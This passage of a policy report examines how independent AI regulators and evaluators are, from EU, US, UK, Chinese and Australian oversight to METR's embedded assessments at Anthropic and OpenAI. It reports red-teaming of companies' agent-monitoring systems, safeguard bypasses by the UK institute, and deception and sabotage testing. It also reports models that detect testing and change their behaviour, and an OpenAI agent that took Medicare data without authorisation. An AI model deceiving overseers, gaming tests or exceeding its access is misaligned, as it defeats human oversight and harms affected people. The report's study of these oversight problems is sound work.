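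| California's emergency office and attorney general | State government | Yes, through required reports | Yes, through the courts | No |
| New York's AI office, from January 2027 | State financial regulator | Yes, through required reports | Yes, through the courts | No |
| Cyberspace Administration of China | Government and Communist Party | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Since August 2026 the EU AI Office has been able to demand documents about a general-purpose model, test the model, and require its developer to reduce a serious risk or withdraw the model. The Commission can fine a developer up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €20 billion could owe €600 million. California's maximum fine is $1 million per violation, which is 0.005 percent of annual revenue for a company that earns $20 billion a year.

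California's law, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents to the state within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger. New York's law requires these reports within 72 hours. Both states can punish a company for hiding a danger, but neither can refuse to let it release a model.

Even the stronger laws apply mainly when a company puts a product on the market. Mehta (2026), in *Macro-Prudential AI Governance*, points out that developers often use their most capable models internally first, and that tools they never intend to sell remain largely outside formal regulation. California partly fills this gap by requiring developers to summarize for the state the catastrophic risks they see in using models internally.

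### Mandates, money and leaders

The AI Security Institute is part of Britain's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, which also tries to attract AI companies and data centres. Japan's nuclear regulator was in a similar position before the Fukushima accident and neglected to use its powers, but the British institute has no regulatory powers. Parliament has not established the institute in law, so ministers can change its role, budget and leadership.

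The American centre has the same problem and much less money. It belongs to the Commerce Department, whose purpose is to help American business. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report, puts its budget at $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. The centre got a new director in April 2026, but he left within days. His replacement resigned after a few months, and in November the centre still had no permanent head.

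The European Commission's AI Office has a unit for AI safety and others that support AI research and adoption. The Commission is also helping to pay for large computing centres where European companies can train models. This gives the Commission a dual mandate, but it has less at stake than the US Atomic Energy Commission did because it does not build the models it regulates. The AI Act provides one outside check, a scientific panel whose members must be independent of AI developers. The panel can formally warn the AI Office about a dangerous model, but the Commission decides how to respond.

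### The AI Act's independence rule

Article 70 of the AI Act requires each EU country to appoint authorities that use their powers "independently, impartially and without bias". The authorities must also have enough money and enough staff who understand AI. They mostly oversee AI products, such as software that screens job applicants, while the AI Office oversees the general-purpose models that such products can be built on.

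Article 70's independence rule is weaker than the one in EU data protection law, which requires "complete independence" and protects the heads of data protection authorities from arbitrary dismissal. Article 70 does not protect an authority's leaders from arbitrary dismissal or say who should appoint them or for how long. A government could formally comply with it even if its agency would score close to zero on Gilardi's index for how well its leaders are protected.

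Governments have used this freedom. Spain created a new AI agency attached to its digital ministry, which also promotes AI. Italy chose its digital agency and its cybersecurity agency, although its data protection authority had argued for a body independent of government. These agencies may still be strict with companies, since a regulator's formal independence is a poor predictor of how it behaves. But they would find it hard to act against a ministry's own AI system, or against a national company that ministers want to protect.

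The Commission can take a country to court for breaking Article 70. Nobody has the same power over the Commission's own AI Office, because Article 70 applies only to national authorities.

### Former employees and investors

Public testing bodies hire from the companies they test because few other people know how to test an advanced model. The British institute's chief technology officer, Jade Leung, came from OpenAI, and so did Paul Christiano, who became head of safety at the American institute in 2024. Elizabeth Kelly, the American institute's first director, left in February 2025 and soon joined Anthropic. No published evidence shows that any of them favoured a past or future employer. The research on patent examiners still gives reason for concern, because AI testers, like those examiners, can expect their best job offers from the firms whose work they judge.

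Investments create a more direct conflict. When Britain appointed the technology investor Ian Hogarth to lead its AI taskforce in 2023, he agreed to sell his holdings in companies that built the models he would test. The United States was less strict with David Sacks, a venture capitalist who became President Trump's AI adviser in 2025. The White House gave him waivers that let him work on AI policy while keeping some investments. In November 2025, *The New York Times* reported that he had at least 449 investments in companies with ties to AI. A spokeswoman denied that he had a conflict of interest and said he had followed the ethics rules.

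Sacks did not run the testing centre, and investors disagree about AI policy. But the public has to trust the judgement of an official who keeps investments under a waiver, and would not have this reason to doubt it if the official sold them.

### What companies asked for and what they got

Companies can also influence oversight before a regulator has any rules to enforce. For *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024), Kevin Wei, Carson Ezell and colleagues interviewed 17 experts on US AI policy about how this happens. Fifteen mentioned agenda-setting, or influencing which problems officials think about. Thirteen mentioned direct advocacy, ten mentioned influence over academic research, and nine mentioned companies' control of information. The experts worried most that regulatory capture would lead to no regulation, weak regulation or rules that served some goals at the expense of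 others.

These counts show which forms of influence experts notice, not how often each one works. Agenda-setting is also hard to distinguish from honest advice, since a company that warns officials about biological weapons may be right. Wei and colleagues recommended more technical expertise inside government and more independent funding for outside experts, which would make officials rely less on companies' explanations.

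The clearest record of lobbying and its results comes from Europe. In November 2023 France, Germany and Italy tried to replace binding rules for general-purpose models with self-regulation. Cédric O, a former French digital minister who advised the French developer Mistral and owned shares in it, had campaigned against strict rules. He denied any conflict of interest. The three governments failed to remove the binding rules, but the European Parliament and the other governments agreed to a lighter version for most models.

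The AI Act states these rules in general terms, so the AI Office organised a code of practice to explain how developers could comply. Independent experts led the drafting, and about 1,000 people took part. In April 2025, two campaign groups, Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, complained that developers had attended special workshops with the drafters, while civil-society groups had far less access. The drafters had practical reasons to meet developers, who would have to apply the code and knew which tests were possible. Meta refused to sign the finished code, saying it went beyond the Act, and Elon Musk's xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, which suggests that the industry did not get everything it wanted.

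Companies had more success with timing. In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus and Mistral, asked for a two-year pause in parts of the AI Act. A Commission spokesman said there would be no pause. Four months later the Commission proposed delaying the duties for high-risk products, such as AI used in hiring, by up to 16 months. It said this was because the technical standards companies needed in order to comply were late.

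Companies lobbied for the delay and benefited from it, but the standards really were late, and a regulator with no sympathy for the companies might also have hesitated to enforce rules that nobody could yet apply in detail. The delay therefore does not meet Carpenter and Moss's standard of proof for capture. The Commission did not propose a similar delay for the main duties on developers of general-purpose models.

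American states have also blocked or weakened AI bills. In 2024 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed a bill that would have required developers to build in a means of shutting down their models. OpenAI, Google and Meta had opposed it. Newsom objected that it covered only the largest models and might give the public a false sense of security. In 2025 New York's legislature passed a bill that would have banned the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but Governor Kathy Hochul agreed to a version without that ban. A political group funded by investors and an OpenAI founder campaigned against the bill's sponsor, arguing that a patchwork of state laws would slow American companies down. Anthropic, by contrast, supported California's later law and gave money to a group that favours regulation.

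### Should testers stay close to companies?

When the British government launched its institute, it said the institute would not be a regulator. A good argument for this is that developers may be more willing to share an unreleased model, or admit that a safeguard failed, if the tester cannot punish them. Researchers may also prefer solving technical problems to preparing legal cases. The tester can then build up knowledge for a separate regulator to use.

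Under this arrangement, the British and American institutes jointly tested new models from Anthropic and OpenAI in late 2024, before their release. In December 2025 the British institute reported that it had found ways around the safeguards of every system it had tested. It also reported that its experts needed about ten minutes to get past one model's safeguards against biological misuse, but more than seven hours for a model released six months later. Developers had worked with the institute to strengthen their safeguards.

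But goodwill does not reliably secure access. In April 2024 *Politico* reported that several leading companies had not let the British institute test their models before release, despite their promises at a summit the previous November. In the inspection model, the institute's knowledge, k, may be excellent, but the penalty, F, is zero. A company will fix a problem if the repair is cheap or if it fears bad publicity, but it has much less reason to delay an important product.

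*From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) uses a stricter standard of accountability. The overseer must be able to see what the company does, make it justify its conduct before a competent body and impose consequences. Rost gives the FDA's control of AI medical devices a strong rating by this standard, because the FDA reviews the devices before sale and can withdraw them afterwards. Most of these devices do one narrow task that reviewers can still assess. Some advanced general-purpose models can detect that they are being tested and change their behaviour, so even a regulator with complete access could misjudge them. Rost made these ratings alone and offers the patterns he found as hypotheses.

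When one body tests AI systems and another enforces the rules, companies will share less with the tester if it must hand its findings to the enforcer, because they will treat it as part of the enforcer. But if the tester keeps its findings confidential, the enforcer may not learn about a danger. Giving the tester a legal right of access would reduce this problem, because a company could no longer respond to a strict report by refusing the next test. The tester could still leave decisions about penalties to others.

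### How both institutes lost the word "safety"

Events in 2025 count against the theory that a tester without powers should be less of a political target than a regulator. In February the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and said it would no longer work on bias or freedom of speech. The department that made these changes announced a partnership the same day with Anthropic, whose models the institute tested, to explore how AI could improve public services.

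In June the US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, renamed the American institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. "Innovators will no longer be limited by these standards", he said. The centre continued to test the industry's products and to work on cyber, biological and chemical dangers, but it now also had to defend the industry abroad by opposing foreign regulation of American technology that the administration considered burdensome.

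Neither change needed a new law, and lacking power did not protect either body's mandate. Their later histories differ. The British institute kept its money and researchers, and its narrower job covered most of what its technical staff already did. It has also remained willing to give unwelcome advice. In a letter published in November 2026, it warned that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that no reliable evidence shows they will work for more powerful systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). A body that served its ministry's interest in promoting AI would have had little reason to say this so plainly.

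### The White House takes charge

The White House has become more involved in running the American centre. In spring 2026 Lutnick invited two White House officials, the science adviser Michael Kratsios and the cyber director Sean Cairncross, to help manage it. By October the administration planned to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House to report to Kratsios and Cairncross, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026). A White House official attributed the move to poor coordination with the Commerce Department. By then the administration had renamed the centre again, as the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), to match Trump's preferred term for AI.

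The public now learns much less from the centre. *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push* (Hsiao, 2026) describes an instruction to stop publishing reports on leading models. In August, members of Congress began asking why the reports had stopped. Critics told the Associated Press that officials might alter or mute findings to please the technology industry. Others thought closeness to Trump could bring the centre more influence and money.

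Industry pressure does not obviously explain the centre's decline, because OpenAI had asked policymakers to give the centre more support. But OpenAI has an interest in the centre. In 2025 it proposed that companies that cooperated voluntarily with the federal government should get relief from state AI laws. As Stigler's theory suggests, a developer would benefit if a weak federal tester replaced stricter state regulators.

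The main federal measure on advanced models is Executive Order 14409, which Trump signed in June 2026. It sets up classified tests of how well a model can carry out cyberattacks. Developers of the most capable models may then give the government access to those models for up to 30 days before releasing them to selected "trusted partners". Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026) notes that the order gives the government no authority to approve or block a launch.

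The director of the National Security Agency, which runs electronic spying, both sets the standard and decides which AI models meet it. In the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), Mingyan Liu argues that no outsider can catch a mistake. She proposes that federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, check the tests. Their contracts restrict outside work, so they do not depend on AI developers for money. The agencies would still make the final decision. The centres depend on the Defense Department, which wants to use AI, so the checks would be more independent of industry than of the government's own programme.

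Secrecy makes the framework hard to judge. The White House finalised it in August but had not published it by September 10, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that the administration later declined to give key documents to the non-profit Protect Democracy Project, despite an agreement that followed a lawsuit. There are good reasons to hide the details of a test for cyberattack skills, but they apply less well to the rules for choosing trusted partners, who get early access to valuable technology.

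Trump prefers AI companies to regulate themselves. Asked in September whether AI needed guardrails, he said "there should be tremendous self-regulation" and that the Justice Department and the FBI could deal with wrongdoing (IANS, *Trump plans to rename AI 'superintelligence'*, 2026). A later president could ask Congress for an AI commission, but after *Trump v. Slaughter* the president could probably fire its members without cause.

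### Oversight as a political weapon

A government that controls AI oversight can use it against companies it dislikes, or against its own citizens. In early 2026 Anthropic refused to let the US military use its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. The Defense Department labelled the company a supply-chain risk, a label meant to protect the military from unsafe suppliers, and President Trump told federal agencies to stop using its products. The department argued that a contractor should not decide how the military may lawfully use what it buys. In March a federal judge in California temporarily blocked the measures, finding that they were probably retaliation for the company's public criticism. In April an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a related designation while it considered the case.

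The government put this pressure on Anthropic without a licensing law. If it had also been able to refuse the company permission to release a model, Anthropic would have found it much harder to say no. This is a serious argument against giving that power to an official the president can dismiss.

China's AI regulators have strong powers but no political independence. Since August 2023, companies offering chatbots that could influence public opinion have had to undergo a security assessment and register with the authorities. The Cyberspace Administration of China can suspend a service, so it has more direct control over releases than any American body. The rules require content to reflect "core socialist values". Under a 2024 technical standard, developers should test their models on banks of questions, and a model should refuse at least 95 percent of the questions it is supposed to refuse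 and no more than 5 percent of acceptable ones.

The Cyberspace Administration is also an office of the Communist Party, so users cannot expect it to protect them from the party. It still has to consider the industry's growth. After companies and scholars commented on a strict draft in 2023, the final rules exempted models that developers do not offer to the public. China's regulatory system is strong, but the government uses much of that power for censorship rather than safety.

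### Burnham's "Manchester Compact"

On November 30, 2026, Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, said that AI might soon improve itself with little human involvement and called on governments to agree that people must always keep control. Britain will lead the G20 group of large economies in 2027 and wants it to adopt a "Manchester Compact". Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) sets out four aims:

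- People can tell when AI is going wrong and step in.
- Developers tell governments and the public about risks and report incidents quickly.
- Independent experts can check how developers manage those risks.
- AI serves purposes such as science and medicine, and bad actors cannot get hold of it.

The AI Security Institute is due to publish proposed standards before the G20 meets in Miami. The government has put another £500 million into a package that includes testing advanced AI, cyber defence and protection for schools, hospitals and councils. More money will help the institute keep its experts. But Burnham only asked companies to be transparent and only offered them the institute's help with independent evaluation. He did not announce a legal right to examine their models, although his party had promised binding rules for the most powerful AI developers in its 2024 manifesto.

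Burnham also created a Cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair. It is meant to both unlock AI's opportunities and manage it safely, so the dual mandate now extends to the prime minister. He can settle disputes between departments, but if he chooses growth over safety, an institute that reports danger will find it harder to appeal to anyone else.

Chatham House's *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026) argues that the plan needs the participation of the United States and China. Both belong to the G20, and most of the leading developers are in one or the other. Neither government has shown much interest in letting outsiders check its companies, and the Soviet Union's rejection of the Baruch Plan shows how easily rivalry can defeat such a proposal. The Compact would require much less than the Baruch Plan, which should make governments more willing to sign it but also make it easier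 for them to ignore.

### Australia plans a regulator

Australia has gone further because an AI system broke into a government website. On June 18, 2026, an OpenAI agent, a model that carries out computer tasks by itself, took information without authorisation from a statistics portal for Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. OpenAI did not tell the government until September, and later apologised for the breach and its slow response.

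On November 10 Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced plans for an AI safety regulator. According to ABC News' *Australia to launch AI safety regulator after OpenAI's breach* (2026), the regulator would enforce standards on every company that develops the most advanced models and wants to operate in Australia. These companies would have to maintain security controls, manage serious risks and quickly report incidents in which a model acted against its developer's intentions. The government has promised financial penalties but has not set their size.

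Albanese called Australia "the first mover in this space", although the EU already has enforceable rules and fines for such companies. A year earlier, his government had decided to rely mainly on existing laws instead of new mandatory rules for AI. Peltzman's theory would predict such a reversal after an accident.

The review that led to the plan was not very independent. According to Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026), a post on a blog that tracks AI incidents, the prime minister's department ran the review with several other agencies, including Services Australia, whose website the agent had entered. The government published 18 recommendations and accepted them all but did not release the findings, so outsiders cannot tell how much weak government security contributed to the breach.

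One recommendation is to consider a deadline for reporting AI safety incidents, and another concerns a possible offence of failing to prevent them. A reporting duty would address OpenAI's three-month delay, but it would depend on the company noticing what its agent had done, unless the new regulator also had the power and staff to examine the company's records.

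## Can AI evaluators be independent when companies control their access?

Private evaluators now examine parts of AI development that few regulators have the power to inspect. AI companies hold the models and their training records, and employ most of the people who understand them. To evaluate a new model, an outsider usually has to ask its developer for access, which the developer can later withdraw.

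### From testing models to working inside companies

OpenAI has let outside groups test early versions of its models since GPT-4, released in 2023. The groups use their own methods to test for a particular danger. For GPT-5, they examined, among other things, whether the model could deceive its overseers, plan laboratory work or carry out cyberattacks. Apollo Research, a British organisation that specialises in studying deception by AI systems, lists in its *Scheming research* a July 2026 assessment of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol for strategic deception and sabotage. Apollo wants outsiders to assess training runs as well as the models they produce.

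METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, studies whether developers are on track to lose control of their AI systems. Some of its tests can only be run from inside a company. According to METR's *Updates*, one of its employees spent three weeks in early 2026 attacking Anthropic's internal systems for monitoring AI agents and found several new weaknesses. In the autumn another employee did the same at OpenAI, with someone from the research group Redwood Research, and also found new weaknesses.

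Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR use their most capable internal models for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. They also let METR read the models' raw chains of thought, the text a model writes while working through a problem. In return, METR could publish only the non-public information that the companies approved.

### The terms of autumn 2026

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, urged AI companies to slow down and to give outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access", so that others could verify any promises the companies made. On October 15 Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a METR team had started work on those terms. A month later, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo, the nonprofit laboratory Transluce, and Goodfire, a company that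 develops tools for studying the inner workings of AI models.

| Term | Anthropic and METR | OpenAI and its four assessors |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Six METR employees get workspace, equipment and internal tools, much like Anthropic's own risk assessors | Each assessor gets access for a particular piece of work |
| Scope | Broad, covering the company's risk assessments | OpenAI and each assessor agree on it |
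| Publication | METR publishes, and Anthropic has no veto | Each assessor publishes independently |
| Company's control | Anthropic can redact predefined categories of sensitive information | OpenAI can redact confidential information and request delays |
| Legal right to stay | None | None |

METR gained a good deal from the new terms. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* under an older agreement that let Anthropic veto it or redact any part of it. They saw only the company's internal risk report. Anthropic redacted nothing, and they did not change their conclusions, but they could not have known that when they started writing. An evaluator who expects a veto may leave out a criticism that the company would have accepted.

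The right to redact still gives Anthropic considerable power, because it decides whether a passage belongs to one of the sensitive categories (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools*, 2026). OpenAI's right to request a delay could also matter. If a developer replaced its best internal model every three months, a six-week delay would hold back a warning for half the time that model was in use.

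Anthropic has made agreements with SecureBio, which studies biological risks, and Accenture, a consulting firm that also helps its clients adopt Anthropic's models. Both get less access than METR and more limited rights to publish.

### Money, friends and free tokens

Anthropic says evaluators should own no shares in the company they evaluate and should not depend on it financially or operationally. METR largely meets the financial part of that standard. It relies on donations, takes no money from AI companies and refuses gifts from employees of the leading developers. It also has a small contract to advise the EU's AI Office. In the six months to August 2026 it raised about $71 million in commitments, so it does not need any one company as a client.

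METR does accept large amounts of free use of the companies' models, measured in tokens, the units of text for which developers charge. SE Gyges's critique *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (2026) argues that tokens worth millions of dollars are a form of payment. Gyges also traces $10 million of METR's funding through the research organisation RAND to Coefficient Giving, a grantmaker whose main funders have invested in Anthropic. Gyges admits that this does not prove anyone meant the money for METR.

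METR's social ties to AI companies are harder to dismiss. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have close friends at AI companies and that it shares a research centre with some of those companies' employees. SE Gyges argues that an accountant with such ties would have to withdraw from an audit. An evaluator may be more reluctant to harm a friend's career than to offend a company. Disclosing the ties lets readers take them into account but does not remove them.

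SE Gyges is less convincing on staffing. METR has far too few people to watch everything that thousands of Anthropic employees do, but its more than two dozen technical staff are enough to investigate a few important questions thoroughly.

METR depends on AI companies most for access. Donations can pay its researchers, but only Anthropic can let them see Anthropic's unreleased models. The other new evaluators also have ties to AI companies. Goodfire, for example, assesses OpenAI, but OpenAI's main rival, Anthropic, bought a stake in it in 2025. Goodfire therefore has little reason to flatter OpenAI, but OpenAI could cite Anthropic's stake to cast doubt on a harsh report.

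### How fast was Anthropic improving its models?

If AI speeds up the research that produces better AI, dangerous abilities may arrive before anyone has prepared for them. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) therefore examined how much faster Anthropic was improving its models and how much of the increase in speed came from AI.

In its investigation from August 12 to October 29, METR studied test scores for unreleased models and internal measurements of training, and interviewed researchers, according to the commentator Markus Brinsa in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026). Anthropic could decline individual requests, but METR got more access than it had expected. METR did not ask to try the unreleased models itself.

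Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not have been surprised by a figure as low as 1.3 times or as high as 3. Part of the evidence was an index that combines many benchmark tests, where Anthropic's scores had risen about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. Other reasonable assumptions about the difficulty of the tests gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9.

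METR attributed roughly 80 percent of the increase to AI but stressed that this was a subjective estimate. If the pace doubled and the effects of the different causes add up, AI accounted for 0.8 of the extra 1.0. Without AI's help, Anthropic would have been improving its models about 1.2 times as fast as before.

In informal polls, employees said on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their work. METR gave these estimates little weight because a researcher who sets up an experiment in an hour may still wait weeks for the result.

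### What Anthropic removed

Anthropic let METR publish its main conclusions but redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. The company said it was removing confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". METR could publish a table describing the important evidence it had and had not been able to discuss, and could say whether its findings depended on redacted material. These disclosures are a useful protection because they at least show readers where the gaps are.

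Anthropic could redact any non-public information under the terms for this assessment, a broader right than it had described in October. The difference may be because METR had begun the work in August.

The missing evidence matters because the benchmark results alone are consistent with anything from almost no acceleration to nearly a tripling. METR settled on about a doubling, partly because of evidence it had seen but could not share. According to Brinsa, METR acknowledged that readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

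Anthropic's reason for the redactions is plausible. A detailed account of how a company sped up its research could help its rivals do the same, and a faster race would increase the danger. But the same details are worth a great deal of money to Anthropic, so it also has a commercial reason to keep them secret. Nobody outside Anthropic and METR can check whether a given redaction was made for safety reasons, commercial reasons or both.

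Liam Byrne, who chairs a committee of Britain's House of Commons, asked Anthropic on November 27 for the full report. White (2026), who heads Anthropic's British and Irish business, refused in a letter of December 4, but accepted that the redactions make it "hard for others to verify METR's work". Byrne (2026) replied the same day that a company can keep information from its competitors and still show it to Parliament in confidence, and asked for a confidential copy by December 11. This is a strong reply to the argument about competitors, provided the committee can keep the report confidential. But Commons committees have little practical power to punish a company that refuses them.

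### Two versions of the August report

In its public risk report of August 2026, Anthropic said AI had sped up its research considerably, but by less than a factor of two. METR also read a private version, in which Anthropic was less certain. Brinsa reports that the central estimate there was just below two, and that Anthropic thought the true figure was probably lower but called a figure above two "plausible". METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the company's own indicators, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative to the public.

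The gap between 1.97 and 2 is trivial, but the public report gave readers a firmer answer than Anthropic had reached internally. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the company's July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but also thought they might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for AI-accelerated research.

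METR (2026) had already found in May that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from AI automating research. The report relied on a small staff survey and counted a missing answer as a "no". METR accepted the conclusion only because other evidence had appeared since.

On November 10, five days after METR published its findings, Anthropic announced that it had met its threshold. It said in an amended securities filing that it based this on "what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress", and not on anything it had observed in current models. METR's criticism may have prompted the announcement, but Anthropic had other reasons to make it. Sam McCandlish, the co-founder responsible for its safety policy, said many of METR's conclusions matched his own. A company that wants to sell shares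 to the public can also be sued if its filing leaves out an important risk, so investors' legal rights may have influenced Anthropic's decision more than METR's access did.

METR was free to contradict Anthropic on a point that embarrassed the company, but nobody has tested that freedom when much more was at stake. METR's May and November reviews both agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe was low. A finding that Anthropic should stop using its best model could cost the company billions of dollars, which would give it a far stronger reason to redact the evidence or end the arrangement.

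Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity, proposes a different way to keep evaluators honest in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026). Cotra argues that they should publish as much of their evidence as possible, so that other scientists can see which evaluators are competent and which are too friendly. METR's November assessment falls well short of this standard, more because of Anthropic's choice than METR's. Cotra also doubts that "verifying" companies' safety claims means much yet, because the claims are too vague to prove or disprove.

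### Are embedded evaluators like bank examiners?

Anthropic has compared its arrangement with METR to that of resident bank examiners, who work full-time inside the banks they oversee. The comparison fits how evaluators learn, because someone who stays for months hears about problems that never reach a formal report and knows whom to ask about them.

AI evaluators lack the powers of US bank examiners, who work for government agencies. The law entitles examiners to see a bank's records, and the bank cannot dismiss them. Their agencies can order the bank to stop an unsafe practice, fine it or remove its managers. SE Gyges is right that a bank cannot opt out of supervision, but exaggerates in writing that bank regulators send people to prison, which only courts can do. In the inspection model, METR may have a bank examiner's knowledge, but the only penalty it can impose is bad publicity. METR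 said in 2024 that it had never meant to claim to provide oversight.

METR does better than the examiners on public disclosure. It can publish its conclusions and state that a company has removed evidence, while US agencies keep their examination reports and ratings secret.

Legal powers have not always made resident examiners tough, either. After the 2008 financial crisis, David Beim, a finance professor at Columbia University, reviewed supervision at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York and found that its staff had often deferred to the banks. The NRC limits how long its resident inspectors stay at one nuclear plant to prevent such deference. A company could also rotate the evaluators in its offices, but with so few qualified people, each replacement would mean losing a good deal of knowledge.

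The nuclear industry's own inspectorate, INPO, may be a closer match. It also knew the plants it inspected well but could not close them. The owner of Peach Bottom acted on INPO's complaints only after the NRC had shut the plant. An AI evaluator might likewise have more influence if it worked beside a regulator that could act on its warnings. METR's contract with the EU's AI Office is a small step toward this, because the AI Office can restrict a model.

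### Changing who chooses, pays and grants access

METR depends most on developers for access, and a legal right of access would address this. A law could let approved evaluators demand a developer's records and require the company to justify each refusal or redaction to a regulator that can see the original. The developer could then no longer punish a harsh report by withdrawing access. However, the risk of leaks would increase, since more people would handle secrets that spies and competitors want. METR disclosed two security incidents of its own in 2026, although it believes the attackers reached nothing sensitive.

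Pooled funding and random assignment have better evidence than most proposals for AI, because both were part of the reform that made factory auditors in Gujarat more honest. Developers would pay into a common fund, and someone other than the developer would choose the evaluator. This would do little for METR, which takes no fees, but it would help evaluators that cannot find rich donors. Random assignment also needs enough qualified evaluators. If four organisations could assess an advanced model and two had conflicts of interest, the developer would know that its evaluator would be one of the other two.

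Cooling-off periods would make evaluators wait before joining a company they had assessed or assessing a former employer. They would weaken the temptation to impress a future employer, but they would not end friendships between evaluators and company staff, and a long cooling-off period could exclude many of the people who understand the newest models.

Expertise and common methods matter too. Irene Solaiman, policy chief of the AI company Hugging Face, told a conference in October that inconsistent methods make evaluations hard to compare, EconoTimes reports. Even an independent evaluator who tests only a model may miss what it can do with the surrounding software that turns it into an agent.

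In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the policy researcher Dean Ball proposes the most developed alternative to a public regulator. Government would license several private bodies to oversee AI developers, and each developer could choose whether to join one. If the body certified that a developer met a high standard of care, the developer would be protected from lawsuits over harm that users caused by misusing its models. Ball thinks a single government regulator would adapt too slowly, while competing bodies could try different methods.

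The private bodies would oversee the whole company and not just one model, because developers change their models often. They could therefore examine models that a company uses only internally, which many current laws barely cover. They could also punish a developer by revoking its certificate, which would end its legal protection. The more lawsuits a developer feared, the more serious this penalty would be.

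The bodies might compete by being lenient. If two charged the same price, but one refused certificates to 20% of developers and the other to 5%, most developers would choose the more lenient one, and the stricter one would have to relax its standards or close. Something similar happened before the 2008 financial crisis, when banks chose and paid the agencies that rated their mortgage investments, and the agencies gave top ratings to many that later failed. With AI, a lenient certificate could expose the public to unsafe systems and would also stop some victims from suing.

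Ball anticipates this "race to the bottom" and includes safeguards against it, with the government overseeing the private bodies. To recognise when a body had certified a developer too leniently, the government would need much of the expertise required to regulate developers directly. Ayres and Braithwaite also wanted competition between watchdogs, but they did not let the firm choose its watchdog. Ball's plan would be safer if a public authority assigned each developer to a private body, although developers might then be less willing to join.

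Companies are already helping to shape the next set of rules. Anthropic and other developers have signed a White House accord that commits them to working with independent auditors or evaluators. Anthropic has also set a target date of December 15, 2026, for its own proposal on how governments could support embedded evaluators, including their funding, access and independence.

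## Have controls worked without an independent regulator?

Proposals to give AI evaluators secure funding and a legal right of access are based on the assumption that independence makes oversight stricter. The best evidence against that assumption comes from the US Navy, which has never had an outside regulator for the reactors in its ships, and from France, which built nearly all its nuclear power stations before it had an independent regulator.

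### The Navy's own regulator

Naval Reactors, a joint office of the US Navy and the Department of Energy, designs the reactors in American submarines and aircraft carriers, oversees their construction, trains the crews and disposes of old reactors. It writes and enforces its own safety standards, and no outside body licenses its work. According to the Department of Energy's *The U.S. Naval Nuclear Propulsion Program* (2025), the office had 97 reactors operating at the end of 2024, about as many as the NRC oversees at power stations. The American Nuclear Society's *Access anywhere, anytime* (2026) reports that the office's ships have travelled more than 179 million miles on nuclear power.

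Admiral Hyman Rickover founded the US Navy's nuclear propulsion programme in 1948 and led it for more than 33 years. Two months after the Three Mile Island accident, he told Congress that the programme had never had a reactor accident in 1,800 reactor-years of operation (Rickover, 1979, *Statement of Admiral H. G. Rickover, USN*). The programme has since passed 7,600 reactor-years.

This record is less decisive than it sounds, because serious accidents are rare everywhere. The world's power reactors have had three major accidents (Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima) in roughly 20,000 reactor-years. At that rate, the Navy should have expected

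7,600 × 3/20,000 = 1.14 accidents

If accidents happen independently, a programme no safer than the world's average power station would have about a 32 percent chance (e^−1.14) of the same accident-free record.

Smaller incidents are better evidence of whether the controls worked. After employees alleged unsafe conditions at the Navy reactor programme's laboratories, Congress asked for an outside review, and GAO (1991) found no basis for the allegations. GAO reviewed more than 1,700 incident reports from the land-based reactors where the Navy trains crews, and none described an accident that had damaged fuel. It also found no evidence that anyone in the programme had received more radiation than the federal limit since 1967. The programme's field offices had carried out 919 audits of environmental, health and safety work in three years.

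A reactor can also endanger a crew in ways the Navy does not count as a reactor accident. In 1963 the submarine *Thresher* sank with 129 people aboard. The Navy's inquiry concluded that a pipe had probably burst and that the reactor had then shut down, leaving the crew without enough power to surface. The programme later changed its procedures so that crews could restart a reactor faster.

### Why the Navy's system worked

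Naval Reactors is not independent of the programme, but it is fairly independent of industry and politicians. Private contractors run its laboratories and make its equipment, while government engineers at headquarters make all the major technical decisions. The office's representatives at each site can stop work. If one of them orders a training reactor to shut down, only the director can let it restart. According to the Naval Reactors Historical Association, the director serves for eight years, longer than most presidents.

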